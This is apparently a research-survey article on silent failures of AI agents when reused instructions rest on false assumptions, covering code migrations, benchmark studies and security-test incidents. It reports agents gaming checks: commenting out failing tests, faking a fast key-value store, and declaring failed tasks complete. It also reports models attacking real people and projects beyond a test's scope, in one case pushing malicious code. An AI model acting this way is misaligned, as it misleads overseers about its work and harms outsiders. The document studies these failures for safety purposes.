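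The agent could not look up a dataset's structure or read outside documentation, so its prompt had to contain everything it needed. For Scio, a prompt that covered every team's habits became unwieldy, and the engineers gave up on automating those pipelines.

For the SQL frameworks, the engineers asked Claude to turn a migration guide for human engineers into a context file. The file had gaps, so the agent had to guess which field in the new dataset replaced which field in the old one, and it often guessed wrong. A human reader could presumably have looked at the data or asked a colleague. Results became solid in most repositories once the engineers added tables listing every mapping. Where the right choice depended on what a pipeline was for, they told the agent to leave the field unchanged and add a comment linking to the human guide.

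Wrong mappings can be hard to see. Suppose the old dataset has a field called `country` and the new one has `signup_country` and `current_country`. The query runs with either field, and the totals for each country look reasonable. With the wrong field, the only error is that people who have moved are counted in the wrong country.

Build-time tests might have caught some wrong guesses, but the SQL repositories rarely had such tests. The agent could not verify its work, so Spotify relied on each owning team to test the change by hand before merging it.

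The company eventually rolled out 240 automated pull requests. The post estimates that this saved ten engineering weeks, the same as its estimate for migrating all 1,800 pipelines by hand. The real saving was probably smaller, because the agent did not handle the Scio pipelines and other teams spent time on testing.

### Checks built on the same assumption

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, explain in general terms how a wrong change can pass. An evaluator *E*, such as a test suite, accepts a program *P* if it meets the written requirements *R* under a model *M* of the environment:

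*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass

People care whether the program does what they intended (*I*) in the real world (*W*). Passing the checks doesn't show whether *R* matches *I* or *M* matches *W*. Even a formal proof shows only that the program meets *R* under *M*. In one of their examples, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. Its version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program regenerated them for each request.

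*R* is largely the same text wherever the instruction is reused, while *I* and *W* differ between repositories. If the author also reuses the checks from the home context, the same mistake can pass them in every repository that differs from that context in the same way.

Even within a single project, tests can share a mistake with the code they cover. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent with about 40 scheduled jobs. One component looked for a registry file in three places, but in production the file was somewhere else, so the component fell back to a mode without filtering for five days. It logged the fallback, but nobody read the log line. Its tests passed the whole time because the test data put the file where the code expected it.

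Adding checks helps only if they miss different faults. Two checks that each miss 20% of faults will together miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if the second check rests on the same false assumption as the first. For this reason, Krentsel and colleagues argue that extra reviewing agents can't eliminate the risk when they all work from the same incomplete requirements and model.

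The self-checks in an altered environment described earlier are a related case, except that there the agent created the false environment itself.

### Errors that appear only in use

*Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two code migrations at Bloomberg, the financial-data company, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The migrations differed in how much the pipeline could check in advance.

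One migration moved C++ projects to the CMake build system. The pipeline compiled each project and ran its unit tests before opening a pull request.

The other changed how Bloomberg packages Python programs, so that each program would declare the libraries it needs. This is hard because a library's name in the code often differs from the name of the package that provides it. A program that imports `yaml` needs the package PyYAML, and one that imports `PIL` needs pillow. A program that declared the wrong package could still build and pass the pipeline's checks, such as starting a script with its `--help` option before and after the change. The error appeared when the owning team deployed and ran the program. The failure may be obvious at that point, but the agent's run is long over and the migration has to start again.

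Bloomberg's engineers counted what had happened to the pull requests at least two months after opening them:

| | Python packaging | C++ build system |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 294 | 2,039 |
| Merged | 10.5% | 34.2% |
| Rejected | 21.8% | 8.1% |
| No decision | 67.7% | 57.7% |

Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the checks, since the owner of a Python program had to take the risk of finding out whether the change worked. They acknowledge that the C++ projects were also more alike, and that the C++ campaign started earlier and had a part-time engineer to support reviews. Some rejected changes were still useful. In 34 of the 51 repositories where owners rejected a Python pull request, the owners later completed the migration themselves, and 14 of them reused most of the agent's changes.

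One developer reported that a Python change had broken some unit tests. The pipeline had not run those tests, so the agent got no feedback from them.

Bloomberg reduced the guesswork by giving the model production records that aren't in the source code, including which libraries each program had loaded and which versions were installed on each cluster of machines. Before the engineers added these records, a range of versions that worked on one cluster could fail on another. The engineers believe the records were essential, but they did not run the pipeline without them for comparison.

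The pipeline could also decline a task, for example if it could not work out a program's dependencies. Among the Python repositories with prompts written for their type, it opened pull requests for 80% of the simplest group and about 55% to 57% of the other two groups. It had deliberately declined most of the rest.

### A plausible result in place of an error

An agent can also pass a check by hiding the problem. InfoQ reports that early versions of Spotify's agent sometimes got a build to pass by commenting out failing tests or downgrading the Java version. A prompt that asks for a passing build can make this more likely in a repository where the requested change can't work.

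In another of Wu's incidents, a logging bug saved a web server's error page in a cache meant for news items. A language model then had to write an industry analysis from the cache. It described a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest. The job relied on the assumption that the cache contained news, much as "delete the staging branch" relies on there being such a branch, and the model produced text that fitted the assumption.

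Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". It is worse than a missing digest, which the user might have noticed.

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of issue reports from four agent projects, found that silent errors were the most frequent symptom, with 108 cases. It also notes that the final response is often not enough to judge whether a run succeeded, because the evidence may be in the tool log or the changed files. Because the count comes from issue reports, it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

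People reading the output found about 70% of the silent failures in Wu's system, after anywhere from 13 hours to 60 days. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks caught almost none of them. This partly reflects how Wu chose the incidents, since each had to include a period when all the automatic indicators looked healthy. The findings also come from a single system with one operator, running mainly on Qwen models.

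The project later built an automated observer to take over some of this reading. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that the observer produced ten silent failures during development. In one, an integration meant to enforce the observer's decisions did nothing. The observer also issued two confident but false reports that a mechanism it was supposed to guard was at fault.

### Too many similar changes to read

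If people find most silent errors by reading, a system that produces changes faster than people can read them will let more errors through. Spotify's engineers now describe review as the bottleneck. Spotify reports a 76% increase in pull request frequency, and most pull requests come from a developer working with an agent.

A reviewer who has seen fifty correct conversions of simple classes in the same migration has good reason to expect the next to be correct too, and may skim the one with an array field. None of these companies measured whether reviewers do this, but it would fit Spotify's remark that wrong changes are hard to spot across thousands of components.

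One of Spotify's proposed solutions is to let the person running a migration approve its pull requests. This would save the owning teams a lot of work, but it would also remove the reviewer most likely to know how a repository differs from the others and give the decision to someone who probably shares the prompt's assumptions.

Another solution is to make the repositories more alike. The Spotify speakers argued that varied code leads to prompts full of conditional instructions, and Spotify reports that its agents do measurably worse in its more fragmented codebases. Standardising the code makes the contexts where an instruction is reused more like the one it was written for, so the same text is safer to reuse. It can't help with code the company doesn't control.

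At Bloomberg, most pull requests got no decision. The migrations had no deadline, and each team had to spend time testing changes whose benefits were mostly long-term. An ignored pull request does no damage, but its author doesn't learn whether the change was right.

### How often passing changes are wrong

Company reports can't provide this rate. Companies choose what to publish, and the people describing these systems usually built them. Neither Spotify nor Bloomberg had a control group, such as similar repositories that engineers migrated by hand during the same period. Spotify claims that agents cut the time needed by 60% to 90% but doesn't say how it measured this. Corchero and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts, checks and models often changed at the same time. The merge rate is no substitute, because a silently wrong change counts as a success if somebody merges it.

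*SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) is a more controlled measurement, though on harder work. Its tasks require an agent to move a whole repository to different technology without changing what the software does. The agent completed the move in 340 runs. Fixed tests found changed behaviour in 252 of these and passed the other 88. Six other coding agents then searched the 88 for hidden differences and rejected 60. Each rejection required a runnable example of the fault.

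About two thirds of the migrations that passed the fixed tests still had a demonstrable error. The rate is probably lower for routine changes, which are much smaller, and a determined search may find differences that no user would ever encounter. But the result shows that passing a fixed set of tests can be weak evidence that behaviour is unchanged.

### A security test that reached real people

Assumptions can also carry over from an older model to a newer one. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, whose agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. In ten runs, they took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most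 serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI assumed that agents in the test would treat only the simulated network as their target. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that no solution existed within the permitted scope, but agents overstepped in some runs with correct instructions too.

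Anthropic had found a similar problem in its own tests, where the false assumption was written into the prompt. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner. One dated from January 2026 and went unnoticed until August, because Anthropic's first search for runs with possible internet access had missed the set of transcripts that contained it.

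Correcting the assumption did not stop Mythos 5 from attacking. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the AISI incident in a simulation with the model's cyber safeguards off. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the attack rate. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately it usually answered that doing so would harm a real person. An explicit instruction not to attack was much more effective, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

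In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios with newer models, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement in the Claude models would carry over to ordinary use, because the newer of these were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning included a correct statement that the tool results were fabricated.

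## Noticing a broken assumption during a run

An agent can inspect the context it is running in, which whoever wrote a reused instruction often can't. It could therefore catch a false assumption that the instruction doesn't state and the tests don't cover. This takes several stages, and experiments that follow agents step by step show where they tend to stop.

### From meeting a change to revising the plan

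Suppose an agent has to count the ERROR, WARNING and INFO lines in some log files. A simple text search works if the files use UTF-8, the most common way of storing text. If they use UTF-16 instead, each letter has an extra zero byte, so the search matches nothing and returns a count of zero without an error.

This is one of the tasks that Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, used to study how agents respond when an assumption about their environment is false. They divide the response into stages:

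| Stage | What it means | In the log task |
|---|---|---|
| Interacted | The agent runs a command that touches the changed part | It searches the logs |
| Observed | The output contains evidence of the change | All three counts are zero |
| Recognised | The agent treats this evidence as unexpected | It doubts the zeros |
| Diagnosed | The agent identifies what has changed, well enough to act on it | It inspects the bytes and finds UTF-16 |
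| Revised | A different method gets past the obstacle | It decodes the files before counting |

One run of GPT-5.4-mini went through every stage and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In a run of GPT-5.5, a stronger model, the agent also found the zeros suspicious but didn't diagnose the problem. It repeated the same kind of search, concluded that the words weren't in the logs and submitted zeros. Without a grader, this would have been a silent failure. One run of each model isn't enough to show which handles broken assumptions better.

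### Breaking one assumption at a time

Singh and colleagues built their tasks with an automated procedure called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection). A task consists of an instruction *I*, an environment *E* and a grader *G*, a program that checks the result. AGNI replaces *E* with an altered environment *E*′ and leaves *I* and *G* unchanged, so it is a controlled version of reusing an instruction in a new context.

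GPT-5.5 does each step that needs a language model. It first attempts a task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt passes. GPT-5.5 then reads these runs and a reference solution, and lists the conditions they relied on but the instruction didn't guarantee, citing evidence for each. The conditions concern what the agent expects to find, which tools it can use, what it is allowed to do and how commands behave.

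Next, GPT-5.5 proposes changes that would each break one of these conditions. For the most promising ones, it builds the altered environment and writes an adapted solution. AGNI then runs several checks:

- The original solution must now fail, which confirms that the broken condition mattered.
- The adapted solution must pass, which confirms that the task is still solvable.
- At least one of eight fresh attempts by GPT-5.5 must pass.
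- Every successful attempt must include a real response to the change, and no attempt may try to trick the grader.

In one altered task, the usual command for keeping a program running in the background fails to start the server the agent needs. In another, a hidden setting adds a folder name to every file in an archive. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the changes at least 4 out of 5 for how plausibly they could arise in practice.

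### How much success the changes cost

Singh and colleagues tested seven models in the same harness, with five runs per task. They used 140 pairs of original and altered command-line tasks from the Endless Terminals collection, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, first on the original tasks and then on the altered ones.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
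|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
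| **Average** | **84.1 → 53.4** | **63.6 → 37.6** | **56.2 → 39.8** |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks in all three collections. On average, a single broken assumption removed between 29% and 41% of the original successes. AGNI keeps only changes that break the original solution, so these figures don't estimate how often reuse fails.

A good score on the original tasks also didn't reliably predict how well a model would cope after the tasks changed. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the change but more than 12 points lower than both afterward. A developer who tested the three models only on the original tasks could easily have picked the wrong one.

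GPT-5.5's scores should be interpreted with care. AGNI excluded altered tasks that GPT-5.5 never solved, which favours it, but the changes also target assumptions from GPT-5.5's runs, which works against it. The other models' runs touched the altered component more than 90% of the time, so the changes were relevant to them too. None of the seven models is a Claude or Gemini model, and newer models may cope better.

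In a further test on Endless Terminals, the instruction included a short note about what was unusual in the environment, with no advice on how to deal with it. Let *P* be the share of runs that pass. The fraction of the loss that the note recovers is

(*P*<sub>with note</sub> − *P*<sub>altered</sub>) / (*P*<sub>original</sub> − *P*<sub>altered</sub>)

This averaged 71.7% and ranged from 59.2% to 82.1% depending on the model. So most of the loss came from having to discover and identify the change, and the rest remained even when the agents knew about it. One sentence about a difference can evidently help a lot, but the author of a reused instruction has to know about the difference to write it.

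### Recognising a problem without diagnosing it

Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each turn of the altered Endless Terminals runs with the stage it reached, to find where runs went wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of their runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% of runs and revised its plan in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 diagnosed it in 55.3% and revised its plan in 47.1%.

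Grok-4.20 therefore lost about 25 points between recognition and diagnosis and another 8 between diagnosis and revision, whereas GPT-5.5 lost only about 3 in total. The comparison is a little uneven, since GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 with none. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on these tasks.

Agents that don't diagnose the problem often try the same thing again. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. Others stop too early. In 31% of its runs, Mistral-Large-3 declared the task finished right after a step that had failed or only partly worked.

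An agent that notices a wrong result can guess at the cause instead of checking it. In one altered task, the agent had to create one settings file for each of three software releases listed in a table, but the table's header row appeared again partway down. A script that skipped only the first line treated the second header as a release and produced four files. In one run, GPT-OSS-120B opened the table, found the extra header and rebuilt the files correctly. In another, it blamed a blank line without opening the table and tried to delete a file that didn't exist. It saw that there were still four files but declared the task complete.

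Runs passed much less often when the agent revised its plan without a diagnosis. Grok-4.20 passed 64% of the runs in which it revised its plan after a diagnosis, compared with 20% when it revised without one. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 96% and 68%, and the other five models showed the same pattern. Differences between tasks probably explain some of this gap, because a change that is easy to diagnose may also be easy to work around.

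Every AGNI task is solvable, so a run counts as a success only if the agent finds a way to finish. In a real repository, the right response might be to stop or ask, and these scores don't measure whether an agent would do so.

### Evidence that agents read and ignore

A failed command at least interrupts the agent's plan. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to something important that doesn't interrupt them. They placed a complete solution to the task in the agent's environment, usually as a file called `solution.sh` in the working folder. They measured how often the solution appeared in the agent's output (discovery) and how often the agent opened, ran or otherwise used it (interaction).

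The main models were gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training. All are weaker than today's leading models.

| Benchmark | Runs with discovery | Runs with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (email, calendars and other apps) | over 90% | under 7% |

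In AppWorld, the solution was available through a command whose help text described it as returning "the complete solution to this task". gpt-oss-120b read this text in 97.5% of its runs but used the command in 0.5%. Clearer labels made no difference. On SWE-Bench, the model opened a file named `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md` in only 7% of runs.

To check whether the agents were avoiding what looked like a trap or a way to cheat, Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to review the agents' written reasoning after each ignored discovery. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and at most 4.9% in which one preferred its own approach. In more than 96% of these runs on SWE-Bench, the agent never mentioned the solution. An agent could have had a reason it didn't write down, but when the researchers interrupted gpt-oss-120b at the moment of discovery and asked whether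 anything it had observed might be relevant, its rate of interaction with the solution on Terminal-Bench rose from 37% to 53%.

The harness also affected this. Giving gpt-oss-120b a file-editing tool as well as the command line improved its success on SWE-Bench but lowered interaction from 17.4% to 11.3%. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with a dedicated editor goes straight to editing and examines its surroundings less. Telling the agent to explore and to investigate every file it found raised interaction on Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37%, and success on the unaltered benchmark from 40.0% to 44.5%.

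A planted solution is unexpected help, and an agent can ignore it and still do the task, so these rates don't measure how often agents ignore a false assumption. But many false assumptions also let the agent carry on, as in the earlier example of the repository with three staging branches.

Engländer and colleagues call the missing ability "environmental curiosity". The position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) would reserve the word "curiosity" for systems that keep a predictive model of their surroundings and update it as they act. It argues that current agents don't do this. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters for the recognition stage because an agent can find an output unexpected only if it had an expectation to compare it with.

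Agents also fail to act on evidence in longer runs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the agents' mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. In a separate example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a repository was. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

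The study covers only failures, so it leaves out runs in which an agent used such evidence and recovered. The runs also came from older public collections, and Claude did the labelling. But newer models can have similar trouble. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents have to work out which factors affect outcomes in an environment that later changes. They gave the same assessment after the change as before it in 36.3% of relevant episodes, and GPT-6-Luna did so in 65.6%.

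### Conditions that agents don't look up

Sometimes the agent sees no evidence of a broken assumption because it doesn't run the command that would reveal it. In one altered AGNI task, GPT-5.5 had to build a login service, but an environment setting overrode the service's database settings and made it crash on startup. In one run, the agent launched the service, read the error and fixed the cause. In another, it only checked that the program file existed, so the crash first appeared during grading.

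*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests this kind of omission with 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. Each starts with an everyday request that carries a requirement the user doesn't mention. The agent can discover the requirement by querying the phone's apps and settings but can't ask the user. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone by following a written specification, and another model checks the agent's actions and the phone's final state against a list of criteria.

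In one scenario, a user asked for help with captions during a lecture. Most agents turned on captions on the iPhone, but the lecture was playing through an Apple TV in the room, which has its own caption settings. The agents could have discovered this with one query about where the sound was going. Across eight models, agents skipped that query in 73% of the scenarios of this type. In a scenario about archiving old documents, 68% of agents didn't check the files' review status and archived some that were awaiting legal review.

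GPT-5.2-pro, the best of the 16 models, met every criterion in 48.3% of scenarios, compared with 39.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 38.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. On average, GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria in a scenario. Longer reasoning added only about 1.5 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and nothing for the others.

These scores make agents look more careless than they would be with ordinary requests. A model made each scenario harder until an agent failed it, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. All 16 models are also old now. Some requirements are debatable, such as turning a user's background sounds back on after a reading session, although human reviewers had to agree unanimously on each scenario.

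The instructions for writing scenarios required wrong actions to succeed without any warning, so that the agent would carry on to the end. The command-line tasks mostly lack this feature, but reused instructions often fail this way. "Archive documents older than two years" might be safe in the office where its author tested it, because that office keeps its legal files elsewhere. In another office, the same instruction could archive files that somebody still needs. No error would prompt the agent to check the files' status, and even if it did check, a badly chosen lookup could miss the answer.

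### What reasoning effort and training can change

More reasoning often helps, but not for every model. On the altered Endless Terminals tasks, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's success from 41.5% to 61.9% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 22.2% to 35.3%. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort (74.7%) and dropped to 70.8% at high. Engländer and colleagues found that the effect also varied by benchmark. More reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's use of the planted solution on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%, but its use in AppWorld stayed near zero at every effort level.

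Singh and colleagues also tried to train the ability directly, using reinforcement learning on a small model, Qwen3-8B. They rewarded the model for each run that passed the grader. The training used 8,000 tasks for every version, none of which appeared in the test. In some versions, the agent also had to label the purpose of every command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying.

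| Training | Original test tasks | Altered test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half ordinary tasks, half altered versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Half ordinary tasks, half altered versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same, with action labels added only at test time | 61.3% | 32.6% |
| The same, with action labels in training and testing | 64.3% | 37.9% |

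Ordinary training mostly taught the model to succeed when its assumptions held. Success rose by 20.6 points on the original tasks but by only 4 on the altered ones. Replacing half of the training tasks with altered ones more than doubled success on altered test tasks and barely lowered it on the originals. The altered tasks therefore apparently did not make the model overcautious in routine work.

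The gains were much smaller on tasks unlike the training material. On altered TB-Lite tasks, success rose only from 2.7% to 5.0% before the labels were added. AGNI had altered Endless Terminals tasks for both training and testing, which may have helped the results on that benchmark. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, also improved when trained on altered tasks, from 24.6% to 35.5% on Endless Terminals and from 2.9% to 5.5% on TB-Lite.

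Another training method, ECHO, also taught Qwen3-8B to predict terminal output. Trained only on ordinary tasks, the model scored 26.3% on the altered test tasks, nearly as high as with reinforcement learning on altered tasks. This fits the idea that an agent needs expectations to recognise a surprise. But ECHO also raised success on the original tasks to 68.7%, so the model may simply have become generally better at command-line work.

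The action labels probably helped by making the agent consider whether its approach was still working. But the prompt that introduced the labels also gave advice, such as to diagnose when an observation was unexpected, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Rewarding the labelled behaviour was less successful. In one version, the model earned extra reward for trying new fixes after it had responded to a failure with a command labelled as diagnosing or revising. The share of failures followed within two commands by one of these labels rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on altered tasks fell to 25.1%. The model had learned to produce the label more often, which doesn't require finding the cause of a failure. Two other reward schemes added less than one point.

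Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned a model to handle unexpected information, using examples of agents making curious first moves, runs in which files vanished and later returned, and runs with disruptive turns that forced the agent to recover. None of these made the model more likely to use a planted solution. The result may differ from AGNI's because of the training method or because of what the agent had to notice. An agent that ignores an AGNI change usually fails and earns no reward, while one that ignores a helpful file can still succeed.

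### When the wrong result looks normal

AGNI's tasks nearly always give the agent some sign that an assumption has broken. Its instructions for building a change require the change to be visible to the agent, for example through a file listing, an error message or a program's behaviour. Some changes show up only if the agent checks its finished work, as with the crashing login service, but every task has a grader that can tell a right result from a wrong one. AGNI could include a task with invoices in two currencies only if somebody had written a grader that checked for the correct total. The results are therefore weaker evidence about assumptions that fail without any visible sign, where success rates could be considerably lower.

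*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared visible and hidden faults on 24 tasks in simulated services such as travel booking and share trading. The experiment introduced a single fault partway through a run. Three kinds of fault (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) gave an explicit error. In the fourth kind, the tool returned a believable but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item.

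Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and in 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs with no planted fault, partly because the simulated services produce some errors of their own. An explicit error raised the rate by about 65 percentage points over that baseline, and a wrong value by only 32.

Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each with and without reasoning. The reasoning versions noticed faults less often (by 9.3 points) but changed their next action more often (by 10.4 points), and the two groups recovered about equally well. Singh and colleagues did find a benefit for two of their models, but they varied the effort of a single model and used changes that lasted for the whole run, whereas Kraishan's faults occurred once. Adding a line to the prompt that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each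 tool result made no measurable difference to how often it noticed a fault.

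## What the tools show and what the user says

An agent can notice a false assumption only if something it reads would have been different had the assumption been true. Zhao and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping the requested action the same while varying what the agent's search tool returned and what the user claimed.

### Settled, refuted and open claims

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The request takes for granted that exactly one reservation fits that name. As in Heim's rule, sets of possible states represent what the agent knows and what the request takes for granted. The agent's evidence *σ* is the set of states that could have produced everything it has seen so far, and a claim *φ* is the set of states in which the claim is true. There are three possibilities:

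- The claim is settled if it holds in every state the evidence allows (*σ* ⊆ *φ*).
- It is refuted if it holds in none of them (*σ* ∩ *φ* = ∅).
- Otherwise it is open.

If the search tool lists every match and returns one reservation, the result confirms the claim that Sophia Silva has only one. If it returns one reservation with `total_matches: 2`, the result refutes the claim, even though the agent has seen only one of the two. If the tool returns only the first match, the agent can't tell whether the claim is true, even if she has just one reservation.

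The agent knows how a tool behaves only from the tool's description. In the experiments, one version of the first-match tool had the same description as the tool that lists everything. An agent that trusted this description would consider the claim settled, so if it acted on the claim, the interface was more at fault than the agent.

### The look-or-ask standard

Under the standard that Zhao and colleagues propose, an agent may act only if every claim behind the action meets at least one of these conditions:

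- The agent has seen that the claim holds.
- The agent asked the user about it, and the user either answered in favour of the action or explicitly authorized it anyway.
- The agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

When the count is two, the agent can open the second reservation or ask the user which one they mean. In general, it should make a read-only call if one can settle the claim, and otherwise ask the user. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,022 steps from tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and found that 89.1% of the missing information was in the system or its policies. Only the user could supply the other 10.9%, such as what "a later flight" meant.

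The look-or-ask standard has a forerunner in distributed computing theory. Moses (2016) proved in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* that if a condition is necessary for an action, then knowing that the condition holds is necessary too. In one example, a cash machine may pay only customers with enough money. Alice has plenty, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and must refuse her. If it paid her without confirming her balance, it would also pay a customer with an empty account whenever the connection was down. The look-or-ask standard is more lenient, because it lets an agent act on an open claim if the agent admits in time that the claim is open.

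By this standard, an action can be wrong even if it turns out well, as when an agent refunds a duplicate charge without checking that it was a duplicate. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do this. When Claude Opus 5 only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, it was right in 97.7% of cases. When it had to gather the evidence and carry out a single action in Claude Code, it succeeded in 60.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 96.5% and 52.7%.

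The single-action failures came mostly from acting too early. Among runs with an attempted action, Opus 5 acted before it had the required evidence in 38.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 45.8%. When they had the evidence, they got the action right at least 97% of the time.

### Two worlds that look the same

Sometimes no amount of looking helps. Take two worlds, one in which Sophia Silva has one reservation and one in which she has two. The user's request and the agent's standing instructions are the same in both. Suppose also that every lookup the agent is allowed to make gives the same results in both (or, if results vary by chance, gives each result with the same probability). Then no agent can act less often in the second world than in the first before it asks a question. The proof takes four steps:

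1. At the start, the agent has the same text to work from in both worlds, so each possible first move is equally likely in both.
2. If that move is a lookup, the result is the same in both worlds, so the agent still has the same text to work from.
3. The same reasoning applies to every further lookup, until the agent makes a move that is not a lookup. It then either acts or asks.
4. The probability that this move is the action is therefore the same in both worlds.

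The proof doesn't depend on the model's ability, so it holds for future models too. Real lookups may differ slightly between the worlds, for example in the reservation number. For this case, Zhao and colleagues show that if the probability of every set of transcripts differs by at most *ε* between the worlds, the probability of acting also differs by at most *ε*.

Adding a line such as "be careful" to the prompt changes the agent's behavior, but the proof applies to the changed agent too. Suppose the original agent cancels the reservation in 95% of runs in both worlds, and the careful one in 10%. The line then prevents most of the unjustified cancellations in the second world and the same share of the justified ones in the first. An approval step before the cancellation tool has the same limit, and so does a second model that reviews the transcript, unless it can look up something the agent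 couldn't. Asking the user can preserve the justified cancellations, but the agent then has to ask every time.

### A second reservation, counted or listed

The experiments used 16 requests like the one about Sophia Silva, from 14 fields. Each agent had a search tool, a tool for opening a record and a tool for one irreversible action, and its system prompt described only its role. Zhao and colleagues ran 36 earlier agents from many vendors, 80 times under each condition, and also tried three of the newest models in October 2026. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agents acted, with the earlier agents averaged.

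| What the search returned | Earlier agents that acted in most runs | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 33 of 36 | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 32 of 36 | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| The first of two, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 32 of 36 | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
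| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 29 of 35 | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 23 of 36 | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both matches | 6 of 36 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

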